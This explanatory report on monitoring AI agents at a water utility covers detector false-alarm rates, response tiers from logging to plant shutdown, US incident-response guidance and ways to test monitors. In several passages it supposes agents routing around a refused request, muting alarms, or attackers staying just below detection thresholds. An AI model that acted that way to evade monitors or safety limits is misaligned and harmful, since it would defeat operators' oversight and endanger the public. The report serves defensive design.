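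A 20% overlap in the detectors' errors still cuts false alarms from 46 a day to 9, but independent errors would produce only about a ninth as many. At a plant, errors overlap when two detectors rely on the same faulty sensor or incomplete maintenance record, or when both flag an annual overhaul as unusual.

In an experiment with ordinary network traffic, *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) combined 12 detectors, each tuned to a false-positive rate of 5%, and raised an alarm if any of them did. If their errors had been independent, the combined false-positive rate would have been 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The measured rate was 36%, so the errors overlapped somewhat but were far from identical. The combination caught almost every unknown attack, but its false-positive rate would make it useless to the water company.

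Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm also means missing more dangerous tasks. If each detector catches 90% of dangerous tasks and they miss tasks independently, the pair catches only 81%. The pair misses even more when the detectors specialise in different attacks. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, compared four industrial detectors on data from a water distribution testbed, using a version of recall for time series. A detector based on message timing scored 0.87 on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, while one based on the physical process scored 0.55. On attacks that prevent operators from seeing the state of the plant, the timing detector scored 0.12 and the process detector 0.77. A company that required both to agree would detect each type of attack no better than the weaker detector does.

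The company would miss the combination at T-200 for the same reason. Friday's request is normal against each agent's baseline, but the warning time shows that it is dangerous. If the company required both checks to agree, it would suppress the only correct alarm. Requiring agreement makes more sense for detectors that look for the same kind of danger using different data, such as two separate level sensors.

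There are less drastic ways to combine detectors. Lenz and colleagues suggest a majority vote that gives more weight to detectors suited to current threats. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021) tests rules for merging evidence from computer networks and physical sensors, including a "cautious" rule designed for sources that partly repeat each other. Wolsing, Kus and colleagues take account of the time between alerts from different industrial detectors in *One IDS is not Enough!* (2023). They report almost no false alarms and better detection than any single detector achieved.

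That result is promising, but *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) says it is still unclear how to combine alerts from network and process detectors sensibly. It proposes a single model of both the network and the process instead.

### Fewer assets, grouped alarms and task context

The company can limit alarms to tasks that could affect physical equipment. If there are 200 of these among the 2,000 daily tasks, with the same false-positive rate as the rest, false alarms fall from 46 to about 5 a day. Precision rises to about 2% if the 200 include all the dangerous tasks. But whoever decides which tasks could affect the equipment may miss some. If they leave out the maintenance calendar, and one in five dangerous tasks goes through it, the company loses a fifth of its recall without noticing.

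Several alarms often have one cause, so the company can present them as one case. *Combining ensemble methods and social network metrics for improving accuracy of OCSVM* (2015) describes a system for SCADA networks that groups alarms by source and then by similarity. The system reduced 10,507 alarms to 22 and labelled each group as possible, medium or severe.

Grouping lowers the number of interruptions, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. It also risks adding a real alarm to a group that an operator has already dismissed. At T-200, for example, Friday's alarm might join Monday's harmless one about the standby pump. The monitor should therefore reopen a group whenever a new condition appears or the warning time gets shorter.

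A monitor with access to the details of an approved inspection can suppress the alarms that the inspection explains. If half of the remaining 5 false alarms a day come from planned maintenance, suppressing those leaves between 2 and 3. But protection is weakest during maintenance, as it was on Piper Alpha. During the inspection of the standby pump, the monitor can ignore the pump being out of service, but it should still raise an alarm if the warning time falls below 20 minutes.

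Even correct context can make a monitor miss more attacks. With Tether's policy, Auto Mode's false-positive rate fell from 35.3% to 14.7% in one set of coding tasks, but it missed 35 of 199 attacks instead of 26. In the other set, the rate fell from 5.7% to 1.7%, and it missed one fewer attack.

People can also supply context after an alarm. When a technician marks a DAICS alarm as the result of a harmless change, such as a hardware or software update, the detector retrains on it within about a second. On the SWaT data, this reduced false alarms from 1,251 to 645. But if the technician is mistaken, the detector learns to accept a real fault.

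### The average time between false alarms

A residual or a cumulative sum produces a continuous stream of scores instead of a verdict on each task. A false-positive rate per reading is misleading here, because it depends on how often the sensor reports. The average time between false alarms is a better measure:

average time between false alarms = hours of normal operation / number of false alarms

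*A Model-Based Approach to Anomaly Detection* (2020) measures how often false alarms occur by the average number of samples until an alarm when nothing is wrong, and weighs this against the number of samples needed to detect a real anomaly. Comparisons between detectors should use hours instead of samples, because 1,000 samples take about 17 minutes at one reading a second but about a week at one every ten minutes.

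The residual check at T-200, with its ten-minute readings and allowance of 0.2, shows the trade-off. Suppose the residuals vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, when the tank is healthy. A standard approximation for cumulative sums then gives one false alarm about every 11 hours at an alarm level of 1, and one about every six and a half days at a level of 2. At the higher level, the check takes about 70 minutes to detect the worn pump instead of 40. It would still detect a frozen sensor at the first comparison after the pump stops, because that residual is much larger.

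One false alarm a week may be acceptable for one tank, but a company with 200 such tanks would get about 31 a day. To get one a day in total, each tank would have to average 200 days between false alarms. That requires an alarm level of about 3.4, at which the worn pump would go unnoticed for two hours.

*Scalable Architecture for Anomaly Detection and Visualization in Power Generating Assets* (2017) deals with the same problem for machines with many sensors. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm across all sensors makes the detector miss more faults, so the paper proposes limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. This helps most when several real faults occur at once. On a day with no real fault, every alarm is false, so a 10% limit on the false discovery rate means a 10% limit on the chance of any alarm that day. The water company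 has no real case on most days, so it would gain little.

### What a silent trial can establish

The company can estimate its own false alarm rate by running the monitor on live data without sending alarms to the operators. Somebody must still review the stored alarms every day, because about one real case will occur every ten days. If the reviewer finds 12 false alarms in 30 days, the estimate is 0.4 a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7.

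A trial with no false alarms puts an upper limit on their rate but doesn't prove that it is zero. If the true rate is λ a day and false alarms occur independently, the chance of N quiet days in a row is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/N, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. The limit is one false alarm every ten days after 30 quiet days, one a month after 90, and one every four months after a year.

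Three quiet days are too few to show that the rate is below one a day, even though this formula implies they are enough. False alarms cluster around overhauls, price changes and new versions of the agents, and a three-day trial would probably include none of these. The trial should cover at least one of each kind of event that the company expects to cause trouble, and it has to start again if the monitor or an agent's model changes substantially.

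A silent trial also lets the company choose its threshold afterwards, because the monitor has stored every score. But a threshold fitted to one month's data will usually do worse the next month. The recall that *Where Does Detection Fail?* reports at a 1% false-positive rate has this limitation, because it depends on the labels of the test data, which nobody has when setting a threshold in advance. The company should choose the threshold using the first part of the trial and count false alarms only in the second part.

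A 30-day trial with no alarms should worry the company. If real cases occur every ten days on average, the trial should contain about three, and the chance that it contains none is only about 5%. The monitor has therefore probably missed something, unless real cases are rarer than the company assumed. The company should first check whether the monitor was receiving any data.

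## Choosing what an alarm does and what a false one costs

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each one does. In the example with a 2.3% false-positive rate, the 46 false alarms a day would bother no one if each only added a line to a log, but they would be unacceptable if each cut off a town's water. The water company therefore has to choose a response for each kind of alarm, as well as the threshold for raising it.

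### Six responses, from a log entry to a stopped plant

The table lists the responses in order of force. The costs are illustrative figures for tank T-200 and cover what the company would lose if there were no danger.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm | Time to take effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor stores the event | Almost nothing | None, but nobody acts until a review | The monitor |
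| Notify | An operator or security analyst gets a message | £20 of staff time | Minutes, or hours if nobody is on duty | The monitor, under rules both teams have agreed |
| Hold | The broker delays one request until someone or something has checked it | £500 | Under a second | The monitor holds it; the control room releases it |
| Read-only | The agent can read data but can't change anything | £2,000 | Seconds | The security team, after calling the control room |
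| Conventional or manual control | The PLC follows approved settings without the agent, or operators run the pumps themselves | £5,000 | Minutes for settings, hours for the water level | The control room |
| Stop | A technician closes the inlet valve | £50,000 | 20 minutes | The control room |

A hold leaves the plant as it was, so if the broker holds Friday's request, the company loses only some cheap electricity. Each hold needs a time limit, after which the broker refuses the request, because the prices it was based on will be out of date. The monitor should never hold a command that lengthens the warning time, such as starting the standby pump while the water is rising. Delaying that command could cause the overflow that the check is meant to prevent.

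To make an agent read-only, the company has to block its commands in the systems that receive them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. At T-200, the company would have to remove the agent's write permission in the broker, the maintenance system and the SCADA configuration, and cancel any pending requests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends giving each agent its own short-lived, revocable credential. Revoking one agent's credential would cut off that agent without affecting the others.

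Making an agent read-only doesn't reverse what it has already done, so a setpoint of 88% would stay in force. The quickest way to restore the safety margin is to put the alarm limit back to 90%, which immediately gives operators 30 minutes' warning, and the technician needs 20. Lowering the setpoint takes much longer because the outlet pump has to remove 130 m³ on top of the inflow, which takes more than four hours if it can move 230 m³ an hour while 200 m³ an hour flows in.

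CISA advises operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, and to include in their incident plans ways to bypass or replace an AI system. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Switching to manual control is therefore riskier at a plant that hasn't done it for years, whether the alarm is real or false.

The company also has to decide who has the authority to act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be able to shut down AI that is built into business software. At a plant, neither is likely to know what the pumps are doing. The security team can better judge whether an outsider has taken over an agent's account, while the control room knows what will happen to the water if a command doesn't arrive. In the table, the security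 team can therefore withdraw an agent's access, but only the control room can make changes to the equipment.

Some events happen too fast to wait for a person to respond. Booz Allen's fastest test run took just over 16 minutes to get from the network perimeter to the control zone, so an analyst who opened the alarm after half an hour would be too late. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The hold is the best response to automate because it is fast, causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

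### Why stopping a plant can be dangerous

For a robotic arm, an emergency stop is usually the safe choice. Many continuous processes cannot be stopped as safely. Glass can solidify in a furnace that loses its heat, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pumps stop along with everything else. Restarting can also be dangerous. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. The escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded and killed 15 people.

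At T-200, stopping the wrong equipment would cause the accident the company wants to prevent. A safe stop begins with closing the inlet valve. If the monitor instead responded to Friday's combination by stopping all pumps, water would keep flowing in and the tank would overflow 36 minutes later.

Closing the valve also reduces the town's water supply, because the PLC slows the outlet pump to hold the setpoint once the inflow stops. To keep supplying water at the usual rate, operators have to switch the pump to manual first. A tank that is 88% full can then supply the town for about 4.4 hours. If the pipes lose pressure after that, dirty water can leak in from the surrounding ground, and the company may have to flush and test the pipes before it restores the supply.

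In manufacturing, the main cost of a false stop is lost production. Siemens's 2024 report on downtime estimated that an hour of unplanned downtime costs a large car plant about $2.3 million and a producer of fast-moving consumer goods $36,000. ABB's 2023 survey of maintenance managers gave about $125,000 an hour for a typical industrial business. Both companies sell products and services that reduce downtime, so they have an interest in high figures. Costs vary so much between industries that a company can't borrow another's estimate. The £50,000 for T-200 is also an assumption, and would mostly cover call-outs, flushing and water tests.

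### How many alarms people can handle

Two widely used documents give limits on alarm rates in control rooms. EEMUA 191, a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, describes an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day per operator likely to be acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage.

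One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. If all 46 of the monitor's daily false alarms went to one operator, they would use up about a third of that allowance, which has to cover the plant's own alarms too. They would also take longer to handle than most process alarms, because an operator can often resolve a low-pressure alarm by opening a valve but has to compare several logs to find out why an agent changed a setpoint. At 15 minutes each, they would take 11.5 hours a day.

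ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that an agent has behaved unusually is a control-room alarm only if the operator can do something about it. The company should send the other messages to the security team and alert the control room only in cases such as a short warning time, where the operator can restore the alarm limit or call the technician.

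The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows what can happen when alarms far exceed these limits. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators struggled for about five hours to stabilise it. Liquid built up in one vessel because a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the displays did not help operators understand what was happening.

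Most of those alarms reported real conditions, so better detectors would not have solved the problem. The equivalent at T-200 would be a pump failure that sets off the level alarm, the residual check, the warning-time check and three agents' baselines at once. The monitor should combine these alarms into one message that gives the cause and the minutes left.

Security teams have a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 who check alarms. The interviewees said that many supposed false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected something legitimate. An alarm on the energy agent's first cost report would be a benign trigger. A more accurate sensor or model can't remove such alarms, but context can, such as a record that a manager asked for the report.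 The study is qualitative and small, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate for the industry.

A larger but less independent survey comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI software for investigating alerts. In 2025 it questioned 282 security leaders, who estimated that their teams received an average of 960 alerts a day and never investigated 40% of them. Even if the true share is half that, a company can't assume that somebody reads every notification.

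### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that harm follows if the monitor does nothing. C(false) is the cost of responding when there was no danger, and C(miss) is the cost of the harm. The average costs are:

- if the company responds: (1 − p) × C(false)
- if it doesn't: p × C(miss)

Responding is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives the rule:

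respond when p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

Suppose an overflow costs £500,000. For a hold that costs £500, the threshold is 500 / 500,500, or about 0.1%, so the company should hold a request even if 998 out of 1,000 such holds are unnecessary. For a stop that costs £50,000, the threshold is 50,000 / 550,000, or about 9%, so at least one stop in 11 has to prevent an overflow.

The rule assumes the response always works. If it prevents the harm only a fraction e of the time, C(miss) in the formula becomes e × C(miss). A hold that works half the time is therefore justified only when the probability is at least about 0.2%.

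The rule uses the probability of an overflow, which is much lower than the probability that the tank is in a dangerous state. On Friday the company can be almost certain that the combination is dangerous, but the tank overflows only if the outlet pump also fails. If the pump fails once every two years on average and the combination would last three days, the chance of a failure in that time is 3/730, or about 0.4%. Operators check the level every 30 minutes, and the technician can still arrive in time if a check comes within 16 minutes of the failure. A failure in the other 14 minutes of each interval leads to an overflow, so the risk of an overflow is about 0.2%.

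This is above the threshold for a hold and far below the threshold for a stop. The same calculation gives a suitable response for other levels of certainty, if every dangerous task carries the same 0.2% risk:

| What the company knows | Chance of an overflow | Strongest response worth its cost | Threshold for that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector with a 2.3% false-positive rate has flagged a task | 0.0004% | Record | Almost zero |
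| A detector with a 0.05% false-positive rate has flagged a task | 0.02% | Notify | 0.004% |
| A request would cut the warning time to 6 minutes when operators need 20 | 0.2% | Hold | 0.1% |
| There is a 2% chance that an outsider controls the energy agent and will make the tank overflow | 2% | Conventional control | 1% |
| The outlet pump has stopped, with all three changes in force | 47% | Stop the inflow | 9% |

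The first two rows give the detector's precision multiplied by 0.2%. They show why a deviation score alone rarely justifies interrupting an agent, while a calculated warning time can. Making the agent read-only, which has a threshold of 0.4%, is a sensible first step in the fourth case while the control room prepares to take over.

The company should choose the mildest response that removes the danger in time. This may be milder than the response in the table, which is the strongest one worth its cost. For example, refusing Friday's request removes the danger as completely as stopping the inflow, at a hundredth of the cost.

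The thresholds also depend on what is at stake. At a car plant where a one-hour stop costs $2.3 million, a false stop can cost more than the accident it is meant to prevent. If the accident would damage $500,000 worth of equipment and hurt nobody, the rule would require a probability of 82% before stopping the line.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first. In practice, operators who have dismissed 99 alarms will probably look less carefully at the next. If they act on only one real alarm in four, the threshold for a notification rises from 0.004% to 0.016%. The better detector in the table gives a probability of 0.017%, so its notifications would barely be worth sending, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

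If the monitor wrongly holds the energy agent's requests every morning for a month, operators may stop trusting it and get used to releasing the requests unread. They may keep doing this after engineers have corrected the error, and the hold then delays requests without anyone checking them. The company can look for this in the broker's log. If an operator released a request two seconds after the message arrived, they probably didn't check it properly.

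People also switch off alarms that annoy them. On Wednesday, for example, the alarm agent raised the limit at T-200 to 98% to reduce nuisance alarms. This removed 24 of the 30 minutes of warning, a loss the formula doesn't include. The same agent must not be able to change the monitor's thresholds, because it may treat the monitor's alarms as a nuisance too.

Injuries don't fit the rule well either. A company could put a price on a death and include it in C(miss), but the threshold would then depend on a number that few people would agree on. It is better to set a minimum that no saving can override, such as the company's 20 minutes of warning time, and to use the cost rule only to choose among options that meet it.

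### A trained agent that resets plant computers

The rule can also be a basis for automating the stronger responses. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) trains a defending agent that decides by itself when to interrupt a plant. Le and Stadler built a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. An attacker starts in the office network, works through the supervisory computers and tries to tamper with the tanks.

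The defending agent can't see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for the traffic between the network's segments, three for the supervisory computers' traffic with the office network, and two for the PLCs' traffic with the supervisory network. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address. This removes the attacker's access but can temporarily disrupt the plant.

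Le and Stadler assigned penalty points to each outcome. A corrupted tank process adds 10 for every 30-second period, and a supervisory computer adds up to 3.5, depending on how far the attacker has got. Resetting a computer adds 2 and resetting a process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulation to keep the total low over 100 periods, or 50 minutes.

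The researchers compared it with a simpler method, much like the cost rule. That method estimates the probability that each process is corrupted, multiplies it by 10, and resets the process if the result exceeds a threshold based on the cost of a reset. With a threshold of 3, it resets a process when the probability is above 30%. The cost rule would set the cutoff at 3 / (3 + 10), or 23%, because it counts the cost of a reset only when there was no danger.

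The best trained agent had lower costs than this method against all three kinds of attacker in the simulation. On the replica, it did worse than in the simulation but almost as well as an agent that could see the full state of the network. The trained agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them after each set of counts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the updates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real defender wouldn't have such a model.

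The study also leaves out operational safety, and its model assumes that resets take effect immediately. This would matter at T-200 if the outlet pump stops while its PLC restarts. A short reboot is harmless because the water rises slowly, but if the pump fails to restart, the company has 75 minutes before an overflow at the original setpoint and only 36 at Friday's. A fixed penalty of 3 points makes a reset look equally acceptable at both setpoints. An automatic response at the tank should calculate the warning time before it interrupts anything.

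Packet counts wouldn't reveal Friday's combination. The water company would get more use from the console Pogorelec suggests, which would show operators the probability that an attacker has taken over each computer. That would supply one of the figures needed for the cost rule and leave the decision to people who know the state of the plant.

### US guidance on stopping and restarting agents

NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires US agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but the practices may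 also apply to companies that deploy them.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend choosing responses to defined scenarios in advance, setting them out in a written policy, and building infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They also ask for mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and for clear criteria to score an incident's severity. At T-200, the warning time could provide such a score.

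The document's central definition, that of a "control incident", is a poor fit for the tank case. It requires agents to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, such as manipulating pumps, valves or other physical actuators without authorisation. But the three agents at T-200 did their assigned jobs within their permissions, so Friday's combination of actions probably wouldn't count. Nor would an overflow caused by hidden instructions in an email, because the document treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. A company that adopts the practices should add its own category for authorised actions that break a safety constraint.

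The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises advice that organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, and should preserve the evidence they need for an investigation. A failed monitor at T-200 doesn't justify stopping the water, because the PLC works without the monitor. Until the monitor is running again, the broker should instead hold every request that could shorten the warning time. Preserving evidence is another reason to be careful with automatic resets, since rebooting a computer can erase records held in its memory.

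*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued as a draft for manufacturers in May 2026, is a more practical guide for the plant equipment itself. It works through three scenarios: a compromised operator console, a theft of data, and an unauthorised command to equipment. The response to the unauthorised command includes isolating the control network and reviewing users' sessions. For recovery, the guide covers reinstalling the engineering software and restoring the PLC's program from a backup.

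Each of these steps would need an addition at T-200. Isolating the control network would stop the agents' commands, but could also cut the monitor off from the maintenance system's data. The monitor would then have to treat the standby pump as unavailable. Restoring the PLC's program would neither bring the standby pump back into service nor return the alarm limit to 90%, because that limit is set in the SCADA system.

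Before restarting agents, organisations should confirm that their monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that agents should resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. Leadership at the water company would also need to know whether the settings are safe. Operators should compare the alarm limit, the setpoint and the standby pump's status with the values that engineers last approved, and correct any differences before the agents regain write access.

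## Testing whether the monitor works

Before the water company lets a monitor hold requests or cut off an agent, it needs evidence that the monitor catches dangerous combinations in time and rarely interrupts harmless work. No single test can show both, because a working plant's records contain months of normal operation but almost no dangerous combinations, while a simulated plant can contain any combination but its normal operation is tidier than a real plant's. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) rate real data as the best source for counting false alarms and the worst for measuring what an attack can do. They rate simulation the opposite way, and a physical testbed as partly suitable for both.

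### Four stages, in order

| Stage | What it measures well | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored records | False alarms, and the share of records the monitor can link | Recall, and what agents do after a refusal |
| Inserted combinations on a test plant | Recall and time to detection | False alarms at the real plant, and combinations nobody inserted |
| Silent trial on live data | False alarms and delays with the real data feeds | Recall for rare dangers, and how operators react |
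| Staged switching-on of responses | How staff handle alarms, and what the responses do to the plant | Whether the monitor would catch a danger that hasn't occurred |

For the replay, the company runs several months of stored logs through the monitor, covering an overhaul and the introduction of a new version of an agent. The records must reach the monitor in the order they originally arrived, because sorting them by event time would hide delays, such as a maintenance log that arrives once a night. Somebody also has to check each alarm, because the logs may contain real dangers that did no harm, such as hours when tank T-200 had no safety margin but the outlet pump kept running.

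In the second stage, testers create dangerous combinations on a simulator or testbed. They write down beforehand which runs are dangerous and when the danger begins, as D'Agati and colleagues did in their experiments with delayed commands. T-200 is simple enough to test completely. It has 25 dangerous states, and the agents can make the three changes in six orders, which gives 150 dangerous runs. Testers should repeat some of these runs with a month between the changes, a slow clock or a missing equipment number.

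People who didn't write the rules should design some of the test cases, or the tests will only confirm that the rules match what their writers had in mind. Some runs should use the real agents instead of scripted commands, because an agent might respond to a refusal by trying another route, such as muting the alarm through the maintenance calendar.

Or's definition of a "silent failure" suggests a strict way to score these runs. It includes any action that a check approves on insufficient evidence, even if the action turns out to be harmless. If testers delete the standby pump's status and the monitor still allows a setpoint of 88%, the monitor has failed, whether or not the pump was available.

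The silent trial then runs the monitor on live data while hiding its alarms from operators. A longer trial lets the company confirm a lower false-alarm rate. The company can also make small, labelled changes, such as moving a setpoint by one percentage point and back, and measure how long each takes to appear in the trace.

Finally, the company switches on one response at a time, starting with notifications, followed by holds at a single tank. Before enabling each response, it should trigger it deliberately when nothing is wrong. Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring the impact of a false response, and describe earlier work that checked whether a false response could ever drive the plant into an unsafe state. Stopping all pumps at T-200 would fail this test. For holds, the company should count outdated commands that went through and valid commands that the check refused, as D'Agati and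 colleagues did.

### What to measure

The company should demand a separate recall figure for each kind of hazardous combination. If 90 of 100 test cases involve conditions that hold at once and 10 involve slow accumulation, a monitor that catches all of the first kind and none of the second still has an overall recall of 90%. Each kind also needs enough test cases. If a monitor catches all 20 cases of one kind, the company can be 95% confident only that its recall for that kind is above about 86%. To raise that lower bound to 95%, the monitor would have to catch 59 cases out of 59. These bounds apply to the plant only if the test cases resemble what will happen there.

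For false alarms, the company should ask for a number per day across all its assets.

The share of actions that the monitor links to the right equipment limits its recall. If it links each record correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will correctly link all three parts of a combination like Friday's only 86% of the time. At 90%, this falls to 73%. The company needs to measure this share for each source system, because a monitor could link 99% of all records and still fail to link any from the maintenance system. The company should also measure how many plant changes the monitor can trace to an agent and a task, because investigators will need this information afterwards.

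Recall also does not measure when the alarm comes. In each row below, the monitor detects the combination at T-200, so its recall for this case is 100%.

| When the alarm comes | Time left before overflow | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday (day five), before the setpoint change runs | The outlet pump is still running | Under a second to hold the request | The tank keeps 45 minutes of warning time |
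| When the outlet pump stops | 36 min | 20 min | 16 minutes to spare |
| 10 minutes after the pump stops | 26 min | 20 min | 6 minutes to spare |
| 30 minutes after the pump stops, at the 98% alarm | 6 min | 20 min | The tank overflows for 14 minutes |

The useful measure is the time between detection and harm, which must be at least as long as the response takes. An alarm that comes more than 16 minutes after the pump stops is too late. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a method meant to raise alarms earlier. In simulations of a standard chemical process, the method gave warnings before a stealthy attack could cause damage.

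### The largest change that goes unnoticed

Any monitor looks good when it is tested only on attacks that are easy to detect. In their first experiments on a water treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues' detector caught every attack when it added up residuals over time. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model and the alarm threshold, and does as much damage as possible while staying just below that threshold. Recall is always zero against this attacker, who never triggers the alarm, so they instead measured how far the attacker could make the plant deviate per unit of time and compared this with the average time between false alarms.

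This test distinguished detectors that had looked equally good. The attacker could push the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage membranes and pipes, in less than three minutes against a linear model of the plant, but needed more than five minutes against the best of the three models.

In another experiment, the attacker made a tank's level reading rise more slowly than the actual water level. The tank had 0.3 m between its high-level mark and its rim. With a cumulative-sum detector tuned to one false alarm every 170 minutes, the attacker could not make the tank spill without being detected. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only by raising many false alarms.

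An average of 170 minutes between false alarms still means more than eight a day from one tank. The estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers had only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms at that rate. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 55 minutes to 13 hours.

The company can apply the same measure to the residual check at T-200, which takes a reading every ten minutes and has an allowance of 0.2 percentage points. If sensor noise is ignored, a level sensor can read too low by this much without triggering an alarm:

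largest unnoticed error = alarm level + 0.2 × number of readings

When the reading is falsely low, the PLC lets the real level rise. At a setpoint of 88%, the tank overflows once the error reaches 12 percentage points.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Largest unnoticed error after an hour | Shortest time to an unnoticed overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 hours | 2.2 points | 9.2 hours |
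| 2 | 6.5 days | 3.2 points | 8.3 hours |
| 3.4 | 200 days | 4.6 points | 7.2 hours |

Raising the alarm level from 1 to 3.4 therefore removes nearly all the false alarms but reduces protection by two hours. None of these settings prevents an overflow within a day, and operators who check the level every half hour would see the same false reading. The company needs a separate float switch to cover this case. A sensor that drifts through dirt or wear could cause the same problem without an attacker.

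The measure also works for authorised actions. With fixed thresholds of 93% and 83%, agents can reduce T-200's warning time from 45 minutes to 21 without breaking the trace rule. The company should decide whether that is acceptable.

### How point adjustment inflates scores

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* says it remains unclear which time-series detectors perform best, largely because evaluation is flawed. One flaw is a common scoring method called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning is that an operator who gets one alarm can examine the rest of the attack.

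Suppose a test day has one reading a second and ten attacks of ten minutes each, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It flags 60 of the 6,000 attack readings and 804 of the 80,400 normal ones, so its precision is 7%, its recall is 1% and its F1 score is 0.02. But each attack has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one flagged reading, and point adjustment then counts every reading in that attack as detected. Precision rises to 88% and F1 to 0.94, even though the flags are random and carry no information about attacks.

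This also happens on real test data. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), random scores achieved an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. A detector that flagged every reading would get about the same unadjusted F1, since roughly 12% of the readings in the SWaT test data are attacks.

A better alternative is the composite F-score, which *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) defines. It counts whole attacks for recall but single readings for precision, and would give the random detector 0.13. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it when a warning at any time during an attack is enough. That isn't the case at T-200, where an alarm 30 minutes after the pump stops comes too late. The same paper describes a variant of point adjustment that counts an attack as detected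 only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings. With one reading a minute, the right limit for a pump failure at Friday's setpoint would be 16 readings. This variant should be used only for recall, because it can still inflate precision.

### One plant, and the wrong kind of danger

A detector tested on only one plant may have learned patterns specific to that plant. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection published up to 2021 in *SoK*. Of these, 509 used a single dataset, and only seven combined public datasets from two sources. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no measure that depended on harmless data, and only 48 of the 609 reported how long detection took.

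*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Its detector is trained on SWaT data and then run, without retraining, on data from WADI, a water distribution testbed. But about 60% of the WADI samples in this test are attacks. A detector that raised an alarm on every sample would have a precision of 60%, so precision in this test is weak evidence of how precise the detector would be in a plant where danger is rare.

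The test cases may also differ from the accidents the monitor needs to catch. In the most common version of SWaT, the attackers interfere with traffic between the controllers and the SCADA system, for example to shut down a pump. They carried out each of the 36 attacks only once, so recall for any one type is nearly impossible to estimate. Lamberts and colleagues reasonably left faults and mistakes out of their review of intrusion detection, since these are not attacks. But the agents at T-200 are not intruders either, so success on SWaT is no evidence that a detector would notice a withdrawn standby pump and a raised alarm limit.

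Random splitting of the data, which inflated one of Zavrak's results, also affects research on industrial attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) argues that a detector trained on a random mix of normal and attack traffic may have learned to recognise only those attacks, so its performance on new ones remains unknown.

### Five detectors on three testbeds

*Where Does Detection Fail?* compares five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. HAI is a testbed that simulates part of its physical process. The table gives each detector's AUROC, and guessing would score 0.5.

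| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.450 | 0.889 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.458 | 0.897 |
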